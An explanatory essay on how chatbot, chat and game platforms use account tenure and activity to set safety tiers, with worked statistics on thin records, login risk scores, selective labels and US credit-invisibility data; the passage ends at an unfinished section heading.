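# Who is locked out when AI safety checks reward long, regular and heavy use

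## How services decide which users get fewer safeguards

Many online services use people's account activity to estimate how risky each account is, and apply stricter safeguards to some accounts than to others. Chatbots, chat platforms and game platforms now do this, most visibly to tell adults from teenagers. This spares most users from having to prove anything about themselves. But the estimates are sometimes wrong, and some of the mistakes affect honest people whose accounts give the service little information.

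OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use over time, and the owner's stated age. When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it defaults to the safer experience. For example, a 52-year-old woman who opened her account last week and has used it twice has provided little information, so she may get a version of ChatGPT meant for teenagers until she proves her age, for instance with a selfie.

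The version she gets depends on a *gate*, a rule that determines whether a user gets a capability, or gets it with fewer safeguards. The gate sorts accounts into *risk tiers*, which are levels of access that a service assigns according to estimated risk. ChatGPT has two here, one for adults and one for teenagers. Most of the evidence consists of *behavioural signals*, meaning anything the service infers from how someone uses an account, such as the account's age (its *tenure*), when and how much its owner uses it, and whether the owner has broken the rules before. Our new user has a *thin record*, a history too short or sparse to support a confident estimate of risk, so the service puts her in the *default tier*, the level for accounts it has too little information about.

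A model like this produces an estimate, so someone has to choose a *threshold*, the confidence the estimate must reach before a user gets access. Suppose a service opens its adult tier only at 95% confidence, and its model puts our user at 90%. (Both figures are invented.) By that estimate, she is nine times as likely to be an adult as a teenager, but the service has still *wrongly held back* an honest user, which statisticians call a false positive. A threshold of 85% would let her in, along with more of the teenagers whom the model misclassifies as adults. Unless the model is perfect, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

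### Four grounds for trusting an account

What a newcomer can do about a closed gate depends on the kind of evidence that the gate accepts.

Some services check who the user is before reducing safeguards. A user can establish this on the first day with a passport, a face scan or a letter from an employer, however little they have used the service. But they must have the document and be willing to show it.

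Other gates depend on the user's past conduct, above all on whether the user has broken the rules. A gate that only tightens safeguards after violations doesn't affect newcomers, but they fail one that requires a record of good conduct before loosening anything, because they have no record yet.

Another ground is how long and how much someone has used the service. Users cannot speed up tenure, and someone who needs a chatbot only twice a year will not build up volume, however honest she is. The key measure for such gates is the *time to trust*, which is how long an honest user must use a service before the gate opens. This ground is easy to confuse with conduct because a phrase such as "a year without violations" includes both. Services have good reason to consider volume, since three thousand harmless requests are better evidence about a person than three. But volume alone does not show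 what the requests were for, and in some settings heavy use is itself a warning sign.

Finally, some services reduce safeguards for users who have a payment card on file, hold a subscription or have spent a certain amount. People with a card and some money can qualify quickly, but those without them may never qualify.

Real systems mix these grounds, often within a single score. ChatGPT's age model combines the user's stated age with tenure and hours of activity. The game platform Roblox (2026) bases its age model on account tenure, frequency of activity, behaviour within sessions, whom users connect with and how their language varies. Many services also offer people the score has misclassified a *step-up check*, an extra proof such as an ID or a selfie that the service demands when behavioural signals do not suffice. Established users can therefore skip the extra proof that others have to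 give.

### ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. The tier for teenagers reduces exposure to graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role play, depictions of self-harm, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. People who give an age under 18 at sign-up get these protections automatically, and the age prediction model is used to find others who should have them.

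*Age prediction in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's current help page, adds the general topics of a user's conversations to the list of signals. It also explains that the model can move an account into the teenagers' tier even if the owner gave an adult's date of birth at the start, so our 52-year-old could be placed there despite having filled in the form correctly.

OpenAI lists tenure as a signal but does not state in either document that an old account looks more adult than a new one, or how many months of use would make a difference. Tenure should help because, if a service admits nobody under 13, the owner of a five-year-old account is at least 18, provided that the owner was honest about the minimum age and has not passed the account on. However, ChatGPT opened to the public only at the end of November 2022, so even its oldest accounts could still belong to people under 18. Tenure therefore cannot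 yet prove adulthood there by itself, and the model has to rely on less conclusive evidence such as hours and topics.

Softer evidence can lead a service to mistake adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adult subscribers who found themselves in the teenagers' version, but did not say how many. Based on the list of signals, its reporter suggested that newer accounts, late-night users and people who ask about subjects that interest teenagers run the greatest risk, and that a long-standing subscription to the costly Pro plan might not protect them. OpenAI did not say this. The reporter's inference fits our invented case but does not show how often such cases occur.

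OpenAI warns that its age predictions can change, and that an updated prediction may move an account into the teenagers' tier even after its owner has long had the adult version. The owner then receives an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or, in Italy, possibly both. A long history that suggests an adult user therefore secures the adult version only provisionally, until the user verifies and OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

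Correcting a wrong placement may also be harder than it first appeared. In January OpenAI promised that wrongly placed users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. It now notes on its help page that the availability of age verification varies by account. Adults whom an updated prediction moved out of the adult version can verify at any time, but other users must check their settings to see whether they have the option. On that wording, adults with little usage history are at a disadvantage, because those whose new accounts started in the teenagers' tier have a weaker assurance than those who lost adult access later.

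OpenAI concedes that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate in the announcement or on the help page. The useful number would be the share of adults whom the model places in the teenagers' tier, split by how long they have had their accounts, because the overall rate could be low even if the rate among newcomers were high.

### Discord's age inference

Discord is a chat platform, first popular with video game players, where some communities (called "servers") and channels are open only to adults. On 9 February 2026 Discord (2026) announced that every user worldwide, new or existing, would start with settings suited to teenagers. Adults could lift these restrictions with a face scan or an ID, and a model running in the background would identify many adults without either check. Users objected loudly, and within weeks the company postponed the global launch to the second half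 of the year.

In *Getting Global Age Assurance Right*, Discord's chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, explained the delay and listed what the model uses: how long an account has existed, whether it has a payment method on file, what types of servers its owner has joined, and general activity patterns. Press coverage at the time also mentioned signs of working hours and how much time a person spends on Discord. The model does not use the content of messages. These signals cover three of the four grounds for trust, and the fourth, identity, is used as the step-up check.

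Discord's system launched globally in the last week of September 2026 and now places each account in an adult group or a teen group, or marks it "unconfirmed" when the model has too little information. New accounts are unconfirmed by default and stay that way until the company has enough information about them. In answers published before the launch, Discord said that it assigns an age group from these signals only when its confidence is high. Discord does not define "high" with a number in these documents or say how long a new account usually waits, so honest new users cannot work out when they will be trusted.

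Unconfirmed Discord users can message friends, make calls and join ordinary servers. They cannot enter age-restricted servers or channels, unblur images that the filters have flagged, or speak in Stage channels, which broadcast a voice to a large audience. Teenagers have nearly the same limits but more privacy by default, according to Discord. A teenager's profile and activity are initially visible only to friends and members of small servers, while an unconfirmed user's are open to every server the user joins. Users can change both privacy settings.

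Many adults lose very little by this. But Vishnevskiy acknowledged in the post that many communities use age-restricted channels for spoilers, politics and heavier conversations, with no adult material in them. Discord promised a separate channel type for spoilers. Where communities still use age-restricted channels for politics, a restriction meant to keep teenagers away from pornography also keeps adults whose age is unconfirmed out of political discussions.

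The company's best-known figure, that more than 90% of users will not have to confirm their age, does not measure how well the model works. Vishnevskiy's own explanation begins by saying that most users never open age-restricted content or change their default safety settings. These users count towards the 90% even if the model cannot estimate their age. In a hypothetical service with 1,000 adult users, 700 never open a restricted channel. Of the other 300, the model classifies 210 as adults and the service asks 90 for proof. The service can truthfully say that 91% of its users never see a check, even though it asked 30% of the adults who wanted restricted content to prove their age.

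Discord has not published an error rate. In its launch post, it claims an accuracy "matching what's possible with biometrics", and on a help page it admits that "a small percent" of accounts will be put in the wrong group. Discord said in February that it had more than 200 million monthly users, so one per cent would be at least two million people. Vishnevskiy also promised to publish a technical account of the method before the global launch, and to report how many users Discord asked to verify, which methods they used, and how often the automated system was enough on its own. Those figures would be welcome, but they would count checks and would not give the share of adults the model misclassified.

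WinFuture's *Discord-Altersprüfung* (2026) reported that in the first days many people were put in the wrong age group or lost access to features altogether, and that a joking post from the company about the faulty update made things worse. Users responded with gory drawings of its mascot. It is unclear how much of this the model caused. Discord traced some of the problems to a bug, since fixed, that showed people as unconfirmed on older versions of the app or kept them out of age-restricted servers on certain mobile devices. Such a bug can affect old accounts as easily as new ones, so the complaints of late September are poor evidence of which users the sorting itself harms.

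In the United Kingdom, however, Discord does not use the estimation model, and every adult who wants the restricted features must confirm their age. Vishnevskiy explained in February that the law in some countries did not yet let the company rely on its own signals. The British rule is more inconvenient for most people, but it treats someone who has been a member for ten years the same as someone who joined today.

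### Spending tiers and filters for repeat violators

Age gates concern ordinary users. Software developers face a different gate when they use a model through its API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. In 2025, OpenAI's developer documentation listed usage tiers based on the total a customer had paid and the days since the first payment. Tier 1 required $5, and tier 5, the highest, required $1,000 and at least 30 days. The tiers mainly limited how many requests a customer could send, but they sometimes also determined access to a model. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024, only developers in tier 5 could use it through the API at first. The amounts and restrictions may have changed since.

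Under those rules, a rich newcomer still had to wait out the month, and a small developer who spent two dollars a month would have needed four decades to reach the top level. Both could see where they stood because OpenAI published how long it took to gain trust, which it has not done for age prediction. The rules are weak evidence of a safety policy, though. Limits on new customers also protect a company against unpaid bills and help it ration scarce computing power, so it is unclear from them how much the company trusts a long payment history.

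Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, bases some of its safeguards on users' conduct. According to its *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company uses detection models to flag potentially harmful content, and safety filters may block Claude's response when content is flagged. If users repeatedly violate its policies, Anthropic may temporarily turn on enhanced filters, which make detection more sensitive. It removes them after a period with few or no violations.

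This rule does not in itself disadvantage newcomers, because everyone starts with the ordinary filters and only a bad record makes them stricter. A good record does not loosen them below the ordinary level. However, Anthropic acknowledges that its filters produce false positives, so someone whose legitimate work keeps triggering them could collect enough flags to look like a repeat offender. The company does not specify how long a user must go without flags before the stricter filters are lifted, or whether months in which the user sent no messages count. If they don't, an occasional user flagged by mistake could stay under the stricter filters for longer than a regular one.

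### How close these systems come to the pure rule

Under a pure rule rewarding long, regular and heavy use, an AI company would withhold help with something dangerous, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or working with hazardous pathogens, and relax that safeguard once an account was old, active and steady enough. None of the systems described above does that. OpenAI's age prediction and Discord's age inference use tenure and activity, but they open up adult content and settings. The API ladder rewarded spending and elapsed time, mainly with higher limits. Anthropic applies enhanced filters in response to violations. AI companies that open stronger security tools to professionals who prove their identity base their trust mainly on who the user is. Companies keep parts of their misuse controls confidential, so a private rule of this kind may exist somewhere, but these public documents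 do not show one. The rule is best treated as an invented example that isolates one mechanism, and the documented systems partly resemble it.

The resemblance is closest in how services treat people they know little about. Discord's unconfirmed tier and OpenAI's safer default both restrict an account because the company lacks information about its owner, without any sign of wrongdoing. A tenure rule for dangerous capabilities would do the same.

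The comparison between age checks and misuse checks is weakest in what the signals have to show. A passport can prove a user's age, and five years of membership show that the user is at least five years old. Those five years don't show that the user is honest, and a user whom a misuse check wrongly restricts would have no single document to prove harmless intent.

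## Why a short record is scored as a risky one

A chatbot service can easily end up scoring a new user with no violations as riskier than a long-standing user who has broken its rules. Suppose one user has had 1,000 interactions over the past year, 20 of which broke the rules, and another joined yesterday and has had ten, all harmless. The first user's record is evidence of risk, but ten interactions are too few to be evidence of much.

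Whether a safety check scores a short record as risky depends on how it turns records into scores. It can use its single best estimate of each user's *violation rate*, the share of interactions that break the rules. The estimate starts from data on users in general and changes as the user's own record grows. If one interaction in 500 breaks the rules across the whole service, a newcomer's estimate starts at about 0.2%, while the estimate for a long-term user who breaks the rules in 2% of interactions is close to 2%. A check that admits users with estimates below 1% lets the newcomer in and keeps the rule-breaker out.

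Alternatively, the service can estimate how high a user's violation rate could plausibly be, given their record. The newcomer's ten harmless interactions rule out very little, since someone who broke the rules a quarter of the time would still have ten clean interactions in a row about one time in 18. At the usual 95% confidence level, the newcomer's rate could be as high as 26%, and the first user's about 3%. A service that requires this upper limit to be below 1% would refuse both, but the newcomer's limit is almost nine times that of the first user, who has 20 known violations.

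A service may still have good reasons to require confidence in its estimates. One serious misuse can do more harm than many needless refusals, and a gate based on the average estimate gives every new account the same favourable start, including those opened by people with bad intentions. Discord and OpenAI require confidence when they estimate age, and lenders have a similar difficulty with people who have thin credit files. The easiest way to see the burden of this requirement is to calculate how long an honest person must wait to meet it.

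### How many clean interactions a gate needs

If each of a user's interactions independently breaks the rules with probability p, the chance of n interactions in a row without a violation is (1 − p)^n. A user with a violation rate of 1% has a 37% chance of completing 100 interactions without a violation, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that a user's rate is below 1%.

To be 95% sure that the rate is below p, the service has to wait until a user at that rate would have only a 5% chance of such a clean run:

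(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

A user needs 299 interactions without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that their violation rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. The 95% describes how reliable the test is, not the chance that a particular user is safe. Of users who break the rules 1% of the time, about 5% would still pass the 299-interaction test.

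Medical researchers use the same calculation when no patient in a small trial has had a particular side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derived the upper limit for such trials and warned against inferring from a few uneventful cases that a treatment is harmless. The limit for n patients is roughly 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3, and statisticians call this the rule of three.

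Everyone needs the same number of clean interactions to be trusted, but people who use the service less often take longer to reach that number. The table compares an honest user who has 30 interactions a day with an equally honest one who has five a week.

| Violation rate to rule out | Clean interactions needed | Wait at 30 a day | Wait at five a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2 days | 12 weeks |
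| 1% | 299 | 10 days | 60 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 days | 11.5 years |

The occasional user waits 42 times as long in every row because she uses the service 1/42 as much. The calculation includes no evidence that she is more dangerous.

Her position is worse if the service counts only recent activity. With a 90-day window, she never has more than about 64 interactions on record, because old ones drop out as fast as she adds new ones. That is enough to rule out a rate of 5%, but she will never reach 299. At the 0.1% standard, even the user with 30 interactions a day falls short, with 2,700 in the window. Only people who average more than 33 a day would qualify.

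Mistakes by the service's filters also delay an occasional user longer than a heavy one. If a filter wrongly records one violation, the number of interactions needed to rule out a violation rate of 1% rises from 299 to 473. The heavy user completes the extra 174 interactions in six days, while the occasional user takes 35 weeks.

All these figures are upper limits, and a service that reads them as estimates will misjudge people with short records. The same problem arises in drug regulation. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that official guidance tells companies to use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in their trials, which can make some of them look more common than they are. Smaller trials give higher limits. In the same way, an honest newcomer's limit starts high and falls as her record grows, even though her behaviour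 hasn't changed.

### What the calculation takes for granted

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety when the filter that checked it misses violations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that researchers who find no reported harm in a trial ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it. If a service's filter catches only half of all violations, 299 apparently clean interactions rule out a violation rate of 2% or more, rather than the 1% or more they would rule out if it caught them all.

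The calculation also assumes the interactions are independent, and in a chatbot they often aren't. Thirty messages about one spreadsheet are closer to a single observation than to thirty. Suppose everything a user does in one day is either all harmless or all part of the same misuse, so that each day counts as one observation. The heavy user then needs 299 days, about ten months, to rule out a rate of 1%. The occasional user needs 60 weeks, about 14 months, if her five weekly interactions fall on different days. The gap between them shrinks from 42 times to 1.4 times, so much of the advantage of heavy use comes from counting messages instead of days.

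Finally, p has to stay the same over time and across tasks. It changes over time if someone behaves well until the gate opens and then misuses the service. It may also differ between tasks. A history of harmless recipe requests reveals little about what a user would do with a tool for finding software flaws, since the user has never had the chance to misuse one. Both problems weaken the evidence from a long record, so a heavy user who passes the test may be less well understood than we would expect from the number 299.

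### When heavy use counts against the user

Heavy use helps when the gate counts clean interactions, but many safeguards count flags instead, which puts heavy users at a disadvantage. Suppose that a filter wrongly flags one harmless interaction in 1,000, and that the service restricts any account with three flags in 90 days. An honest user with 30 interactions a day has 2,700 in that time, so she can expect 2.7 false flags and has a 51% chance of being wrongly restricted. An honest user with five interactions a week has about 64, and her chance of being restricted is about one in 25,000.

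Anthropic's enhanced filters respond to repeated violations, though the company doesn't publish how many trigger them. A rule that tightens safeguards after enough flags would therefore be the worst kind for heavy users, who would do best under one that loosens safeguards after enough clean interactions.

A service could try to be even-handed by dividing each user's flags by their interactions. This protects the heavy user, whose 2.7 expected flags become a rate of 0.1%, but it exposes the occasional user to bad luck. She has about a 6% chance of at least one false flag in 90 days, and a single flag in 64 interactions gives her a rate of 1.6%, sixteen times the filter's true error rate.

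False flags also limit how strict a gate that counts clean interactions can be. If the filter wrongly flags one interaction in 1,000, an honest user has only a 5% chance of completing 2,995 interactions without a flag. Unless someone reviews the flags and removes the mistaken ones, the service cannot use that filter to show that a user's violation rate is below 0.1%, because the filter's errors alone produce flags at that rate.

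### What login records show

The best measurements of how record length affects honest people come from login security. In *risk-based authentication*, a service compares each login with earlier ones and demands a step-up check, often a code sent by email, when something looks unusual. The aim is to stop a thief who has the right password. Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, published a formula for the risk score and tested it on data from LinkedIn, the professional network. With unusually suspicious features left out, it can be written as:

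score = [p(x₁) / p(x₁ | user)] × [p(x₂) / p(x₂ | user)] × … × p(user | attack) / p(user | legitimate)

Each x is a feature of the login, such as the internet address or the browser. The bracketed terms compare how common that feature is among all logins with how common it is in this user's history, so a rare browser that the owner always uses lowers the score. The last term compares how likely an attacker is to pick this account with how likely a legitimate login is to come from its owner.

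In *What's in Score for Website Users*, Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (2021) tested this formula on 9,555 logins to an e-learning site by 780 medical students. They assumed that attackers were equally likely to target every account and used each user's share of all logins as p(user | legitimate). Because the formula divides by that share, a user with three logins gets eight times the risk score of a user with 24, other things being equal.

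This penalty makes sense when the danger is a stolen password. If thieves log in to every account once a year, they account for one login in 25 when the owner logs in 24 times, and one in four when the owner logs in three times. But the argument doesn't apply to misuse by the owner, because using an account rarely doesn't make the owner's requests more dangerous.

Designers must decide separately how to score a user with no history. Freeman and colleagues tested only accounts with at least one earlier login, because they had not designed the model for accounts without any. In *Risk-Based Authentication for OpenStack*, Unsel, Wiefling and colleagues (2023) checked their own version against reference code that gives a user the system has never seen a score of zero, the lowest possible risk. The same formula that rates three logins as riskier than 24 can therefore rate no logins as safest, because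 a programmer had to choose some value.

On the e-learning site, honest users needed very little login history. Wiefling and colleagues tested targeted attacks, in which the attacker knows the victim's password, city, browser and device. When they set the threshold to block 99.45% of these attacks, one stored login was enough for the median user to face a step-up check at fewer than half of their logins. Blocking 99.92% required ten stored logins. Many honest users therefore still faced checks. The attacks were simulated, and more than four-fifths of the students logged in daily or several times a week, so the study provides little evidence about people who log in rarely.

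*Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) analysed a year of logins at Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company. The data covered 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts, of which 12.5 million succeeded. When the system was set to block 99% of targeted attacks, the typical daily user had to pass an extra check at every fourth login. Users who logged in weekly or less often had to pass one almost every time.

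Those two figures make the pattern look more regular than it was. At a slightly stricter setting, people who logged in less than once a month faced significantly more checks than daily users, but the difference between weekly and daily users was not statistically significant. The researchers also left out the people with the thinnest records, because they had too few logins to classify.

They attribute the gap mainly to the time between logins. Someone who returns after two months is more likely to have a new phone, an updated browser or a different internet address that no longer matches the stored record. An occasional user's record is therefore shorter and more out of date, and collecting more old logins would fix only the first problem.

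Frequent users, however, face more checks per year. A person who logs in every day and faces a check every fourth time has about 90 checks a year, while someone who logs in monthly and faces one every time has 12. The researchers expected most occasional users to accept a check at every login. They were more worried that people surprised by a check after several months might be unable to pass it, for example because they no longer use the email address on file. A person who can't pass can lose the account after a single check.

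The Telenor data also allow a rough estimate of how long users take to build a sufficient record. To block 99.5% of targeted attacks while keeping checks below half of logins, the system needed four stored logins from daily users and at least eight from everyone else. A daily user reaches that number in four days, while someone who logs in once a month needs at least eight months. The median user logged in only twice during the year.

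Deleting old records makes this worse, as in the 90-day example. When Wiefling and colleagues kept less than six months of history and set the system to block at least 99% of targeted attacks, even daily users faced a check at almost every login. They recommended keeping six to twelve months of data, which reduces users' privacy.

Equal treatment would also weaken security. To give people who log in less than monthly about the same experience as daily users, the service would have to lower its target from blocking 99.5% of targeted attacks to blocking 97%, which would let six times as many through. Targeted attacks are a minority, since about 97% of the attacks the researchers identified came from outside the victim's country and were much easier to spot.

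An easier remedy may be to judge each user against others with equally short histories. The researchers noticed that honest users' risk scores fell steadily as their histories grew, so a single fixed threshold would flag more newcomers. They trained a model to set a more lenient threshold for short histories and a stricter one for long histories. In a test over the full year, the median user never faced checks at more than half of logins, even with more than 99.5% of targeted attacks blocked. But the protection was less stable, with the share of targeted attacks blocked ranging from 86% to 99.6% depending on which logins the researchers used for training. These figures also combine accounts of all ages, so they could hide weaker protection for the newest ones.

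### Why a refusal leaves nothing to learn from

Another advantage of a step-up check over a refusal is that it can add to the user's record. In the OpenStack system that Unsel and colleagues built, when a user enters the emailed code correctly, the system adds the login to their history and treats the unfamiliar device or address as "already seen" from then on. If the score is so high that the system rejects the login outright, it adds no entry, and the next attempt from the same device looks just as strange.

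The people who build these systems have the same trouble learning from refusals. When Freeman and colleagues needed examples of attacks to test their formula, they could not use the logins that LinkedIn's existing defences had blocked. Apart from one known attack by a network of hijacked computers, nobody knew which of those logins had been attacks, and the researchers believed that most had not been. LinkedIn therefore had no reliable way to count how many legitimate logins it had blocked.

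Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, meaning that the outcome is known only for people the decision-maker accepted. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. A chatbot company can still see a refused user's ordinary requests, but not what she would have done with the capability it withheld. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proves that if a fixed threshold wrongly excludes a group, a new rule that fits the accepted cases as well as possible can keep excluding it. More data doesn't help, because all of it comes from people the threshold already accepts.

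Retraining can make the error worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example in which everyone is trustworthy. Nine in ten people belong to one type and the rest to another. The model has one adjustable number, which can raise one type's score only by lowering the other's, and it happens to start out favouring the smaller type. The service therefore accepts only people of that type and gets data only on them. Because they all behave well, retraining pushes the number as far as it will go in the same direction. With data on everyone, retraining would have moved the number to zero, and the service would have accepted them all.

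The example is deliberately extreme, and a more flexible model could raise one group's scores without lowering another's. But it shows that a model can have excellent results among the users it accepts while refusing nine honest people out of ten. Fairness checks can fail for the same reason. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a measure calculated only from accepted people misses any disparity among those rejected.

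This kind of error can arise without prejudice or an unusual model. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, modelled employers who want only the best worker and who learn from one another's past hires. The two groups of workers are equally skilled, but one is smaller, so employers have fewer examples from it and are more likely to misjudge it by chance. If they overrate the smaller group, they hire from it and soon discover the mistake, but if they underrate it, they stop hiring from it and the mistake can last indefinitely, which the economists call "perpetual underestimation". In their model, a subsidy for hiring from the smaller group solves the problem, and the government can withdraw it once employers have enough data.

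The general remedy is to accept some people because little is known about them. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) tested this on applications to a large American company. One algorithm chose whom to interview by its best estimate of each applicant's chance of being hired. Another used the most optimistic estimate consistent with the data, which favours applicants whose chances are more uncertain. A gate that requires confidence does the opposite, because it counts uncertainty against the person.

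Under the company's existing practice, 9.4% of the people it interviewed were Black or Hispanic. The algorithm that used the best estimate cut this to 4.2%, and the optimistic one raised it to 24.3%. The company hired 10% of the people its recruiters chose to interview. The researchers estimated that this hiring rate would have been 32% with the best estimate and 27% with the optimistic one. They inferred part of this from similar applicants, because nobody knows how people who were never interviewed would have done. Giving uncertain applicants the benefit of the doubt appears to have lowered the hiring rate by five percentage points compared with the best estimate, but both algorithms did far better than the recruiters.

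An unsuccessful interview wastes an afternoon, but mistakenly helping someone with a dangerous pathogen could be catastrophic, so a service cannot give users it is unsure about a trial of every capability. For less dangerous capabilities, it could admit a small random sample of the users it would normally refuse and watch them more closely. This would give it its first estimate of how many of its refusals were wrong.

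## What lending shows about people with no credit record

Lenders judged strangers by their records long before chatbot companies did, and researchers have counted the people in the United States whose records are too short to judge. Three credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) collect reports on Americans' loans and credit cards. Scoring firms use these records to calculate credit scores, which typically rank people by how likely they are to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years.

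*Data Point* (Brevoort, Grimm and Kambara, 2015), a report for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, divided adults without a credit score into two groups. People are *credit invisible* if the credit bureaus have no file on them. They are *unscorable* if their file is too thin (few or very new accounts) or too stale (no recent activity). The equivalents on a chatbot service would be someone who has just signed up, someone who has used it twice, and someone who comes back after two years away.

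### How many people have no score

Nobody keeps a list of people without credit records, so Brevoort and colleagues subtracted the number of credit records in each neighbourhood from the number of adults in the 2010 census. They estimated that 26 million adults (11%) were credit invisible, meaning they had no credit record, and that another 19.4 million (8.3%) were unscorable, about half of them because their records were stale.

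More than 80% of 18- and 19-year-olds had no credit score, and over ten million of the 26 million people with no credit record were under 25. But more than half of the people with stale records were between 25 and 50, so waiting for people to get older would not have solved the problem.

In low-income neighbourhoods, almost 30% of adults had no credit record and about 15% had one that couldn't be scored, compared with 4% and 5% in upper-income neighbourhoods. About 15% of Black and Hispanic adults had no credit record, compared with 9% of White and Asian adults. Credit files don't record race, so the researchers assumed that everyone of the same age in a neighbourhood was equally likely to lack a record. They thought this assumption probably understated the racial gap.

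Ten years later the CFPB corrected its figures. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, explained that the original sample had left out records containing only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. The 2015 report had therefore counted millions of people with such records as having none. It also made a smaller mistake in the other direction, counting people whose files contained only lender enquiries as having a record.

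| Share of US adults | 2010, original | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| Record too thin to score | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Record too stale to score | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Scored | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The correction mainly reclassified people from "no record" to "unscorable". American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was* is right about people with no file, but the correction lowered the estimated share of adults without a score in 2010 by only about one percentage point. The distinction matters little to someone whose bank requires a score, but it affects the remedy, because a person whose only entry is an unpaid debt needs different help from a person with no entries.

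In 2020, seven million adults had no credit record and about 25 million had a record that could not be scored. Kambara and Luce left the breakdown by age, income and race to later work, so the group figures above still come from the incomplete data. On average, the shares of people with no record in those figures must be nearly twice the true shares, and the error may be larger for some groups than for others.

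The old figure of 26 million is still in use despite the correction. CFPB's *Who are the credit invisibles?*, a page on the bureau's own website, still gave it in June 2026. *Unlocking Financial Mobility Through Rent Reporting*, an article by Abbey and Gonzales, gives it too. Wemimo Abbey works for Esusu, a company that reports tenants' rent payments to the credit bureaus. The figure circulated for ten years as an official statistic, and companies that sell ways of building credit have little reason to replace it with a smaller one. By coincidence, 26 million is now close to the number of people with an unscorable record.

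### Why thin files produce less accurate scores

A thin credit file can also hurt people who have a score, because the score may be a poor predictor of whether they will repay. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) measured this using TransUnion records on 50 million people from 2009 to 2017, linked to property deeds and marketing data. The study inferred minority status from names and addresses, and defined low-income applicants as the bottom quarter by estimated income.

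Applicants who were refused a mortgage have no mortgage repayment record, so the study checked whether they later fell 90 days behind on a car loan, credit card or home-equity loan. This worked because 91% of them had some other credit product. Because the method relies on other credit, the study covers people with thin credit files much better than people with no file.

Their main measure was the chance that the score ranks a random person who later defaults as riskier than a random person who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5, and a score that always ranked them correctly would get 1. The commercial score they studied got 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. It got 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income applicants.

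Blattner and Nelson found that biased modelling, in which a scoring model fits the majority better than everyone else, explained almost none of the gap between minority and non-minority applicants. They trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, first with everyone together and then separately for each group. With one machine-learning method, the gap was 0.047 with the shared model and 0.048 with separate ones. Giving the smaller group more weight in training also barely changed it.

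Differences in the credit records themselves explained much more of the gap in accuracy. The score's accuracy was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Differences in the length of files, past defaults and the mix of loans accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap by minority status and 53% of the gap by income. Most of the remaining gap was among people who had never defaulted, perhaps because their incomes were less stable or because some lenders didn't report missed payments. Adding records of payday loans did not narrow the gap.

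Even so, on the same test data, the machine-learning model raised accuracy for minority applicants from 0.774 to 0.840, above the commercial score's 0.829 for everyone else. The gap persisted because the model also improved accuracy for everyone else, but an honest person who was wrongly refused would still have reason to want the better model.

### How an inaccurate score becomes a refusal

A sensible lender relies less on a score it knows to be inaccurate and more on the average for similar applicants. In a simplified version of Blattner and Nelson's model, with the score as the only evidence, the lender's estimate is:

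estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average

w = variance of true creditworthiness / (variance of true creditworthiness + variance of the score's errors)

Suppose the lender accepts estimates of 60 or more, the group average is 50, and an applicant scores 70. If the score is accurate enough for w, the weight on her own score, to be 0.8, her estimate is 66 and she gets the loan. If w is 0.4, her estimate is 58 and she doesn't, although her score is the same. A less accurate score can also help an applicant. If the group average is 65, someone who scores 55 is refused at w = 0.8, with an estimate of 57, and accepted at w = 0.4, with an estimate of 61.

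Blattner and Nelson estimated that the typical error in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for non-minority applicants. They then simulated a mortgage market in which scores were equally precise for both groups. The approval rate for minority applicants rose from 37.4% to 45.4%, closing about half of the gap with non-minority applicants, whose rate was 54.5%. Nearly half of that gain came from fewer mistaken rejections.

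For low-income applicants, the approval rate rose only from 35.7% to 36.5%, partly because more precise scores also identified people whom lenders had been wrong to accept. According to the paper's summary, equal precision removes about half of the disparity for disadvantaged groups, but for approvals this is true only for minority applicants.

The simulation left differences in default risk unchanged, and these account for much of the remaining gap. Blattner and Nelson note that such differences can themselves result from disadvantages such as discrimination at work. They also looked for prejudice among lenders by comparing borrowers who barely qualified for a loan. If lenders set a higher bar for minority applicants, the minority borrowers in this group should default less often than the others. Instead, 6.9% of them defaulted, compared with 6.3% of the non-minority borrowers. These estimates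 show no sign of prejudice, but they are too imprecise to rule it out.

### What lets people in

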